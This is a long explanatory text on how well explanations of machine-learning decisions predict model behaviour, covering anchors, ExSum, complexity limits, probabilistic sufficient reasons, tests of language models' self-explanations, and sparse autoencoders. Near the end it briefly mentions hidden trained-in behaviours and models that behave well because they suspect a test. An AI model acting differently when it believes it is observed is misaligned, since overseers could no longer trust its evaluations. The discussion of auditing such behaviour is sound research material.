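The step-by-step search favours coverage only indirectly, since short rules tend to apply to more cases. A fuller version keeps several candidate rules at each step and compares their coverage. Suppose an applicant has a low income, high debts and a new job. The rules "low income and high debts" and "low income and a new job" both have a precision of 100%, but the first applies to 18% of applicants and the second to 12%, so the search would choose the first to explain his refusal. If he then raised his income, the model would refuse him again because of his debts and his new job. An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a decision, which suits a loan officer asking "Why?" better than an applicant asking what to change.

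The length of the anchor depends on how the model behaves near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one applicant, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" required both a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. The researchers warn that cases near the boundary between two decisions may need even longer anchors.

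A very short anchor can reveal a fault in a model. Given a photograph of a dog, one model answered "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

The 95% applies only to inputs like the ones the method generates. For text, it replaces words outside the anchor with similar words of the same grammatical type. For tables, it draws the other values from real records. If Ana's bank drew its records from a branch where everyone with a low income also had a new job, "low income" alone would have a precision of 100%. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method has to sort continuous features into bins, may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high, and needs a lot of computation for sampling.

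A reader may not apply a rule the way its author intended. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, therefore defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model and precision as how often they are right when they try. It added effort as a third measure. In the user study reported in *Anchors*, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases with higher precision and less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none. That fits the design of anchors, since someone who sees that a condition fails has a reason not to guess.

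### General lessons from local explanations

Most local explanations, including LIME's and SHAP's, don't come with a rule for where they apply, and people generalize from them anyway. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) developed a way to test such generalizations. They took a neural network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and used SHAP to score how much each word contributed. In a sentence about a script that was "still memorable for some great one-liners", the word "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that very positive words get high scores and that words such as "for" have no effect.

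ExSum turns a conclusion like this into a rule with two parts, the words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. It then measures three things:

- coverage, the share of all words to which the rule applies
- validity, the share of those words whose scores fall in the range
- sharpness, one minus the probability that a random word's score would fall in the range

Validity is the precision of the rule. Sharpness measures specificity, at least for claims about numbers, because a narrow range rules out more than a wide one.

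The rule "words at least as positive as 'memorable' score 0.48 or more" had a coverage of 1.6% and a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity was only 3.1%, meaning that nearly every word it applied to broke it. Zhou and colleagues could raise the validity to 90.4% by extending the range down to −0.01, but this lowered the sharpness to 28.6%. The extended rule barely distinguishes very positive words from others, because about 71% of all words score in the same range. The other conclusion, that stop words such as "the" and "of" score between −0.05 and 0.05, held more often, but still for only 64% of them.

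Studying more explanations helped only to a limited extent. Zhou and colleagues simulated someone who studies one, ten or thirty explanations and draws rules from them in various ways. With ten, only one rule from one method had a validity above 80%. With thirty, giving every word its own range allowed higher coverage and validity, but this took more than 500 rules and still covered less than 60% of the words in new sentences. Similar words often had very different ranges, so a reader could not have summarised the rules.

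They then spent about three hours writing nine rules by hand, using software to adjust the ranges. The rules together covered every word, and on 1,910 new sentences they had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. Rules for small groups of words could be more specific. Sharpness was about 84% for strongly negative adjectives, which made up 3.2% of the words, and 23.5% for stop words, which made up almost half. All nine rules had a validity of around 90%, so the rules that covered more varied words were vaguer rather than less valid.

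A second test used LIME scores on a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing, and it gave similar results. Eleven rules covered every word, with a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1%. When a word appeared in both questions, Zhou and colleagues could predict its score in one question from its match in the other. The predictions were accurate to within 0.07 when the model classified the questions as having different meanings, but needed a margin of 0.18 when it classified them as having the same meaning.

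These results show how hard it is to generalize from word scores, which isn't quite the same as how irregular the model is. A word's effect can depend on the words around it, and a single score per word can't express that, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The scores for stop words may also depend on how SHAP works, because it hides words from the model and so creates ungrammatical sentences, which this model tended to rate as more negative. ExSum's warning still applies to people who read a few local explanations and think they understand the model. They should write down the general claim, check it on new cases, and see how vague it has to become before it is usually true.

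### How short an accurate explanation can be

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses algorithmic information theory to study how simple an explanation can be for a given accuracy. He treats an explanation as a function *g* that, like the model *f*, gives an output for every input. He measures how complex each function is by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

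His basic theorem states that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a constant, then *g* differs from *f* on at least one input. If the two functions agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

Simple explanations can still be accurate under the theorem. Kolmogorov complexity depends on what a model computes, not on its size. If a network with a billion parameters made the same decisions as Ana's bank, the two-of-three rule would explain it perfectly. The theorem also guarantees only one wrong answer, which might concern an applicant who could never exist. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. That doesn't follow if "negligible" means rare, because his bound concerns the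 worst error on any input. A simple explanation could be wrong about only one applicant in a billion and still be consistent with his theorem.

For truly irregular models, the error is large. Rao considers a function that gives a random yes or no for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* conditions. His counting argument shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For the coin-toss model with 20 conditions, that covers any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, which is too strong, because someone could store four-fifths of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong only about a tenth of the time.

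Rao also compares local and global explanations. For a given limit on complexity, the smallest worst-case error an explanation can achieve is never larger for a neighbourhood than for the whole input space, since any explanation that works everywhere also works in the neighbourhood. The two errors can be equal. For example, if a model refuses everybody, a local explanation of it can't be simpler than the global one.

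To get a sense of the possible difference, suppose a model has *d* features between 0 and 1, and its score can't change faster than *L* times the distance between two applicants. One can always explain it to within an error of δ by dividing the space into a grid of small cells and giving one score for each. This takes about

(*L*√*d* / 2δ)*ᵈ*

cells. With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 729 cells for three features and about a trillion for ten. A simple model needs far fewer, but this method has to work for every model that meets the condition. A local explanation for the people within a distance of 0.1 of one applicant needs only one number, her own score.

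Rao makes the stronger claim that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood. His proof supports this only if *Lr* is no greater than δ, so that a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the region into cells and argues that a short program can work out which cell an applicant is in. But the program must also contain each cell's score or a way to calculate it, and the proof leaves this out. So the theory supports short explanations for very small regions, in which the model's score hardly changes. These explanations are short because they contain little information beyond the fact that people very close to the applicant get about the same score.

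### Finding the smallest reason

An explanation can be short and still take a long time to find. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare the work of finding local and global explanations. They use sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision by themselves. A set is a local sufficient reason if, once those features have the values they have for a particular person, no change to the others can alter the decision. For Ana, income and debts are enough. A set is a global sufficient reason if it works in this way for every possible person. In symbols, the set *S* must satisfy

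*f*(*x*_S; *z*_rest) = *f*(*x*) for all *x* and *z*,

where the left-hand side is the decision for someone with *x*'s values on the features in *S* and *z*'s values on the rest.

For Ana's bank, the global reason has to include all three features because each can change the decision for someone. For example, a high debt share would change it for someone whose only problem is a low income. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature belongs in the smallest global reason exactly when changing it alone would alter the decision for at least one possible person. So there is only one minimal global reason, and one can find it by testing the features one at a time.

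One case can have many minimal local reasons. An applicant with all three problems has three such reasons, since any two of his problems are enough. If the bank checked 21 conditions and refused people who met at least 11, someone who met all 21 would have 352,716 minimal reasons. In that example they all have the same length, but in other models some are much shorter than others, and finding the shortest can mean searching through an enormous number of them.

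The results differ between types of model:

| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes it manageable. All known methods for solving NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even a tool that solved NP-complete problems instantly would probably not make them easy.

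With decision trees, it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient, locally or globally, so the local version is hard only because of the search. With neural networks, even the check is hard. But finding a global reason takes only about as many checks as there are features, and existing verification tools can attempt each one, whereas finding the shortest local reason can take exponentially many.

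Linear classifiers reverse the pattern. To explain one person's decision, one can easily calculate how much each feature contributes to the score and keep the largest contributions until the rest couldn't change the decision. Finding a global reason may require checking a huge number of combinations, because one has to know whether many small contributions could ever add up to change somebody's decision.

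Whether local or global explanations are easier to compute also depends on the question. For a neural network, it is easy to check whether changing one feature would alter the decision for one particular person, but hard to check this for everybody. For all three types of model, it is equally hard locally and globally to calculate what share of possible inputs keep the same decision once some features are fixed.

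### Allowing some mistakes

Requiring a reason to hold without exception often makes it too long to be useful. A global reason must then include every feature that could matter to anyone, which may be all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies reasons that only have to hold with a given probability. Its local measure is precision, as defined earlier: the probability that someone with the same values as *x* on the chosen features gets the same decision. Its global measure averages this precision over all applicants.

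For the 1,000 applicants at Ana's bank, the two measures are:

| Features in the explanation | Local, for Ana | Global, average over everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 59.7% |
| Income | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Income and time in job | 54.5% | 83.4% |
| Income and debts | 100% | 86.5% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

When the bank adds time in job to income, the local figure falls from 70.6% to 54.5%, because Ana is now grouped with low-income people who are not new to their jobs, and the model accepts many of them. The global figure rises. Splitting a group can make decisions more mixed in one of the smaller groups, as happened with Ana's, but on average people end up in groups that are at least as uniform. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global measure.

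Suppose the bank wants the smallest set of features that reaches 70%. This search is much easier in the global version, because if a set falls short, so does every smaller set inside it, and the bank can ignore them all. In the local version, a smaller set may pass even when a larger one fails. For example, "income and time in job" falls short at 54.5%, but "income" alone passes.

If probabilities are measured on a fixed dataset, a simple procedure finds a minimal global reason for any model that runs in a reasonable time. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the least useful one, stopping when another removal would take the probability below the target. The remaining set is minimal in that removing any feature would miss the target, but a different set might be smaller. For neural networks and ensembles of trees, no efficient procedure can always find even a minimal local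 reason, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Finding the shortest set is harder, but if the features are also independent, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a global reason whose length is within a bounded factor of the shortest. This factor is constant for a fixed dataset, although it can be large. For local reasons, no efficient method can guarantee any such bound, again unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record. The global version is easier because its measure changes predictably as features are added. The earlier argument from uniqueness no longer applies, since there can be exponentially many minimal global reasons when some mistakes are allowed.

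A fixed dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of features, so a reason that fits it may miss how the model behaves elsewhere. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore query the model on new inputs, without needing access to its internals. They look for the set of features, up to a fixed size, with the best global measure. If each feature has finitely many values, every value has some chance of occurring, and the features are independent, their algorithm finds a set whose error is within a chosen margin of the best possible, with high probability. Earlier results show that the corresponding local problem remains hard for neural networks and decision trees.

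The algorithm uses a formula for the error of a set of features. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each of the bank's three conditions holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be +1 if a condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let +1 stand for a refusal and −1 for an acceptance. The two-of-three rule is then

*f* = ½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*.

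The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1. The global error of a set of features is

½ × (1 − the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only those features).

A set with one feature captures one term, so its error is ½ × (1 − ¼), or 37.5%. With two features the error is 25%, and with all three it is zero. The algorithm estimates the large coefficients by running the model on pairs of inputs that share some of their values. It then drops features with little influence and tries every allowed combination of the rest.

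This method can find interactions that a one-at-a-time search misses. If the bank refused people with an odd number of problems, the formula would be *f* = *abc*. Knowing one or two features would be no better than knowing none, so a search that adds one feature at a time would find no improvement and stop. Koriche and Bounia built an artificial model that combined a pattern like this with one feature that was useful by itself. Their algorithm found the perfect set in all 40 runs. The one-at-a-time search picked the useful feature first and got stuck at an error of 25% in 28 of the 30 runs where three or more features were allowed.

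On real data, the new algorithm did only slightly better than the simpler search. In tests on neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features each, it found the best possible set of features in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the simpler search. But the simpler search's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible. The simpler search took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets reported in most detail.

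The explanations themselves are less impressive. For a German credit dataset, the best set of three features was the status of the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings. Its error was 24.7%, and the best set of five features only reduced this to 21.7%. Even if two applicants match on all five features, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the model treats them differently. The test also assumed that the features were independent, which isn't true of real applicants' finances. And because a set of features doesn't include the model's decisions, a reader who wants to predict the model from three yes-or-no features also needs to know what it usually does for each of the eight combinations.

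### Short to state, hard to find

Ana's own reason, a low income and high debts, takes one line and needs no table of combinations. Someone who already has it can check it quickly by sampling. But when a model has many features, finding a reason that short can be hard, because a wrong guess gives little help with the next one. Rao's results don't contradict the results about search, because Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the shortest program, not the time needed to find it.

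The hardness results also concern the worst cases and the shortest possible reasons. Anchors avoids this difficulty by accepting any rule that passes its precision test, even though a shorter or broader one may exist. If there are few enough features, the bank can test every possible set. With 20 features and at most five in an explanation, there are 21,700 sets. For a text of 1,000 words, there are more than eight trillion sets of five words, so any method has to skip almost all of them.

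## Checking whether a language model's explanation predicts its behaviour

Finding a short reason for a model's decision can take a long search, but a language model will write one for its own answer in seconds. This self-explanation doesn't state which cases it covers. For example, a model asked whether eagles can fly might answer, "Yes, because all birds can fly." That reason might hold only for eagles, for most birds or for every bird. A reader who takes it literally will expect the model to say yes about penguins too. If the model says no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions.

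The sentence about birds, unlike a rule such as "low income and high debts", leaves readers to decide which other cases it covers. Most readers will apply it to some other cases, because they already have the answer about eagles.

The eagle example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which also gives a real case. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim, people there don't commonly eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct. But when asked about pork belly, GPT-4 said it is not hard to find in Casablanca.

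### How the test works

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Chen and colleagues measured it in five steps:

1. They asked the model a question and recorded its answer and explanation.
2. They had language models write changed questions that the explanation seemed to bear on.
3. A judge read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and predicted the model's answer to each changed question. The judge could also decide that the explanation didn't settle the matter.
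4. They put the changed questions to the model.
5. They compared its answers with the predictions.

As before, write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to question *x* and *g*(*x*) for the answer the judge infers from the explanation. Let *C* be the set of changed questions that the judge could answer. Then

precision = the share of questions *x* in *C* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

generality = 1 − the average of α(*x*, *x*′) over all pairs of different questions in *C*,

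where α is a score for how similar two questions are. Precision works as it did for rules, except that *C* replaces the region.

One of the similarity scores in the study divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of words that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. If the third question is "Can sparrows fly?", every pair has a similarity of 1/3, and the generality is 0.67. If the third question is instead "Could a robin cross a river?", it shares no words with the others, so the average similarity drops to 1/9 and the generality rises to 0.89.

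Both sets of questions test the same explanation, "all birds can fly", so its coverage hasn't changed. Measuring coverage would require a representative sample of the questions people might ask, which generality doesn't need because it only measures how much the questions in *C* differ from each other. An explanation that applied to thousands of nearly identical questions could have high coverage in a dataset full of them and still have low generality.

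Judges often disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, one model's explanation gave lifespans of about 20 years for monkeys and 80 for humans as the reason a monkey would not outlive a human. Some judges thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told judges to make a prediction only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, implied an answer. Under this rule, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores might answer no and score lower, even though its answer is consistent with its explanation.

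### Convincing explanations and predictive ones

The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the other, the model chose the better of two replies to a post. It either reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. These are the precision scores:

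| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, justified afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, justified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

On StrategyQA, about 80% of predictions were right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Having the model explain its reasoning before answering made little difference, although one might expect this to reveal more about how it reached the answer.

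To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had rejected. On StrategyQA questions that the models had answered correctly, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

The study also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 using ranks). The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so disagreement among them doesn't account for the result. The study concludes that training models to write explanations people like may not make those explanations more predictive.

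The evidence against a strong link is good, but the study could have missed a modest one. It generated ten changed questions for each StrategyQA explanation, and judges could answer about 59% of them. Each explanation's precision is therefore based on about six questions, so the score is noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The same caution applies to the finding that precision had almost no correlation with generality.

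Precision also has two weaknesses. An explanation so vague that the judge can use it to predict the answer to only one changed question can still score 100%, because the judge sets the other questions aside. A judge may also predict correctly without using the explanation. For example, if a model says that a cheetah can't outrun a car, most people will guess that it says the same about a sports car.

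### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the test has to change for tasks with longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points. For a news summary, one point might be that a summary should mention the key event. They count a changed article only if it contains everything the explanation refers to. Precision is the share of the points that appear in the model's summary of the changed article.

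For medical advice, they divided the points into facts about the patient and suggestions. A changed question counts if it includes all the facts, and precision is the share of the suggestions that the model repeats. Human annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on both tasks:

| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
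| News summaries | Afterwards | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Afterwards | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 found a similar gap. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarizing, better than they explain answers that depend on stored knowledge. But the explanations also differed in their level of detail. The summary prompt required abstract explanations and included a warning that being too specific would be heavily penalized, while the medical prompt asked for the patient's details, possible causes and recommended actions. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, whichever model wrote it, so predicting that it will is much safer than predicting that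 the model will recommend a particular treatment. The summary explanations may therefore have scored well on both measures partly because they were so general.

Medical advice should also change when the facts do. In the paper's example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The symptoms are the same and the new advice is sensible, but the change in advice lowers the explanation's score.

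Some of the gap may come from the testing process. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the summary explanations into points, but only 57% of the medical ones. Only 52 of the 90 changed medical questions contained all the facts they needed.

### What the explanation adds

To find out whether an explanation helps, one can compare predictions made with and without it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did this on StrategyQA. The judge first saw the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and then saw the same items with the explanation. The gain is

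accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 supplied the explanations, and two other language models acted as judges. Averaged over all the explained models and seven kinds of changed question, the gains were:

| Judge | Step-by-step reasoning | Rationale written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger (GPT-4.1) | 0.149 | 0.156 |

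Fuller reasoning helped the judges no more than a rationale written afterwards. The stronger judge gained less from explanations, mainly because it already predicted better without them.

Part of these gains comes from judges guessing more often, because a judge could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. For example, on the changed questions that GPT-4 wrote, the weaker judge guessed 57% of the time without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and 91% of the time with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

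People, who had to answer yes or no every time, gained much less. Across 28 student volunteers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each kind, a difference that small could easily be chance. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing the questions a second time, since the explanations came in the second phase. Even so, readers whose confidence rises much more than their accuracy are likely to rely too heavily on the explanation.

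The volunteers also wrote down how they made their predictions. They did best when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail in the explanation that didn't determine the model's answer led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

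The form of an explanation may matter more than its length. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared models' own rationales with written descriptions of feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the step-by-step rationales were substantially more useful for predicting the models' behaviour.

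Replacing human judges with language models is risky. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a model acting as judge can predict behaviour without using the explanation, so its accuracy may be a poor measure of how much the explanation helped.

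### Testing within a stated region

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) set an explicit limit on how far the test cases could differ from the original. It turned records from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover into questions. For most of the datasets, the test questions came from other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. An explanation of the model's decision about one heart patient therefore had to help predict its decisions about very similar patients.

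Because a judge who is already 95% accurate can't improve much, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30%. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of questions and five language models as judges. On average, every model's explanations helped the judges, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The normalized gain was largest on diabetes (43%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

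In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one of the moral dilemmas, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. That principle seems to cover every dilemma with equal numbers, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

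### Explaining unexpected behaviour

The tests so far start from questions that researchers chose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to mostly real user prompts. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt.
2. Another model reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour.
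3. An investigating model edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, runs the original model again, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. CHIVE renamed the two inputs and counted how often Gemma still got the range wrong:

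| Names of the inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, b | 3% |

These results also show how abstract the explanation should be. "Names that suggest the limits of a range cause the error" fits the whole table. Blaming only the names "max" and "min" is too narrow, since "upper" and "lower" often cause the error too. "Gemma can't do the arithmetic" is too broad, because Gemma nearly always succeeds when the names are "a" and "b".

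Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether a judge could predict the effect of such edits. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep random variation from deciding the labels, the researchers labelled an edit true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded edits that fell in between.

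They also gave the judge tools that read the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. An activation oracle answers questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into labelled features. The judge could use one of these tools up to five times for each edit. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the results were:

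| What the judge had | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

The score is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools beat reading the conversation. The result was the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

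The tools often described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered in one set of 479. In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and the judge wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

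The tools may still be useful, since similar ones have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that they had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the judge alter the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. In practice, anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The tools matter most for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a likely test. Their failure on questions with checkable answers is a reason to be cautious about what they report when researchers can't check.

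The study also trained models to explain their own behaviour and to name specific edits that would change it. Before this training, the models' explanations hadn't helped judges. Afterwards, they helped weaker judges but made stronger ones less accurate, because the suggested edits were often wrong. The positive results from Mayne and colleagues may depend on their simpler task, in which every case was a short list of known features.

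### Good predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing what causes them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Self-explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But explanations from models with no access to the original model's internal state still provided most of the gain.

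Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge. They trained two models on the same data about how one of them behaved, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it.

They also give an example of an explanation that names the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The explanation "It picks this show because it's famous" would still predict the choice perfectly in any test that kept the list in the same order.

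### Choosing the changed questions

The score depends on who writes the changed questions and how, because someone has to think of changes such as reordering the list. In the study by Hong and Roth, people without explanations predicted 82% of the model's answers correctly when the change was to a word such as "all" or "some", and 36% when the change reversed an assumption behind the question. A test with more questions of one kind would have a different average, even with the same explanations.

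Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together, as with the applicant who had all three problems. Invented changes can also produce people who couldn't exist. Real records avoid impossible cases, which is one reason Mayne and colleagues prefer them. But if two features nearly always occur together in the data, real records may not show which of them the model uses.

Questions that are too far from the original test something other than the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the 2023 study, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the judge needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include.

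Attempts to improve explanations have the same problem. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of test to train models. Karvonen and colleagues report that its method gained 35 points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points on a more general set of benchmark questions.

Even with well-chosen questions, the model may not give the same answer twice, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single run as definitive. To estimate how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal judge who always predicts the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, that judge would have a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the real judges, so randomness explains some of the real judges' errors but not most of them.

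Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers decide which changes to a question matter to them. If a language model had refused Ana's loan, the bank should test the model's explanation on the changes she might make before reapplying. The bank would run the model on her application with a higher income, with smaller debt payments, and with a higher income from a new job.

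## Describing a model's internal states

Running a model on altered versions of Ana's application would show which changes affect its answer, but not what the model had inferred before answering, such as her age or that the application was a test. Researchers look for such inferences in the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of activations didn't help judges predict the effect of an edit to the prompt, but auditors also use these descriptions to find things that a model represents but never mentions. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so a description in words must omit most of that information.

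### Features and their labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few at a time. If *h* is an activation, the autoencoder computes

*z* = *s*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂,

where *s* turns negative numbers into zero. Training brings the rebuilt activation *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the feature fires on a passage when its entry is above zero. The matching column of *W*₂ is the feature's direction, which is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation.

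This training doesn't name the features. To label one, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. The summary, perhaps "plural nouns", becomes the label. To score the label, researchers give it to another language model with some new passages and ask it to predict where the feature fires.

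The research group EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier. Its example is a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences contain "stop", and the feature fires on 40 of them, 30 with "don't stop" and 10 with "won't stop". Precision is defined as it was for rules. Recall, in this example, is the share of those 40 sentences that the label covers.

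| Label | Sentences covered | Feature fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 200 | 40 | 20% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 30 | 30 | 100% | 75% |
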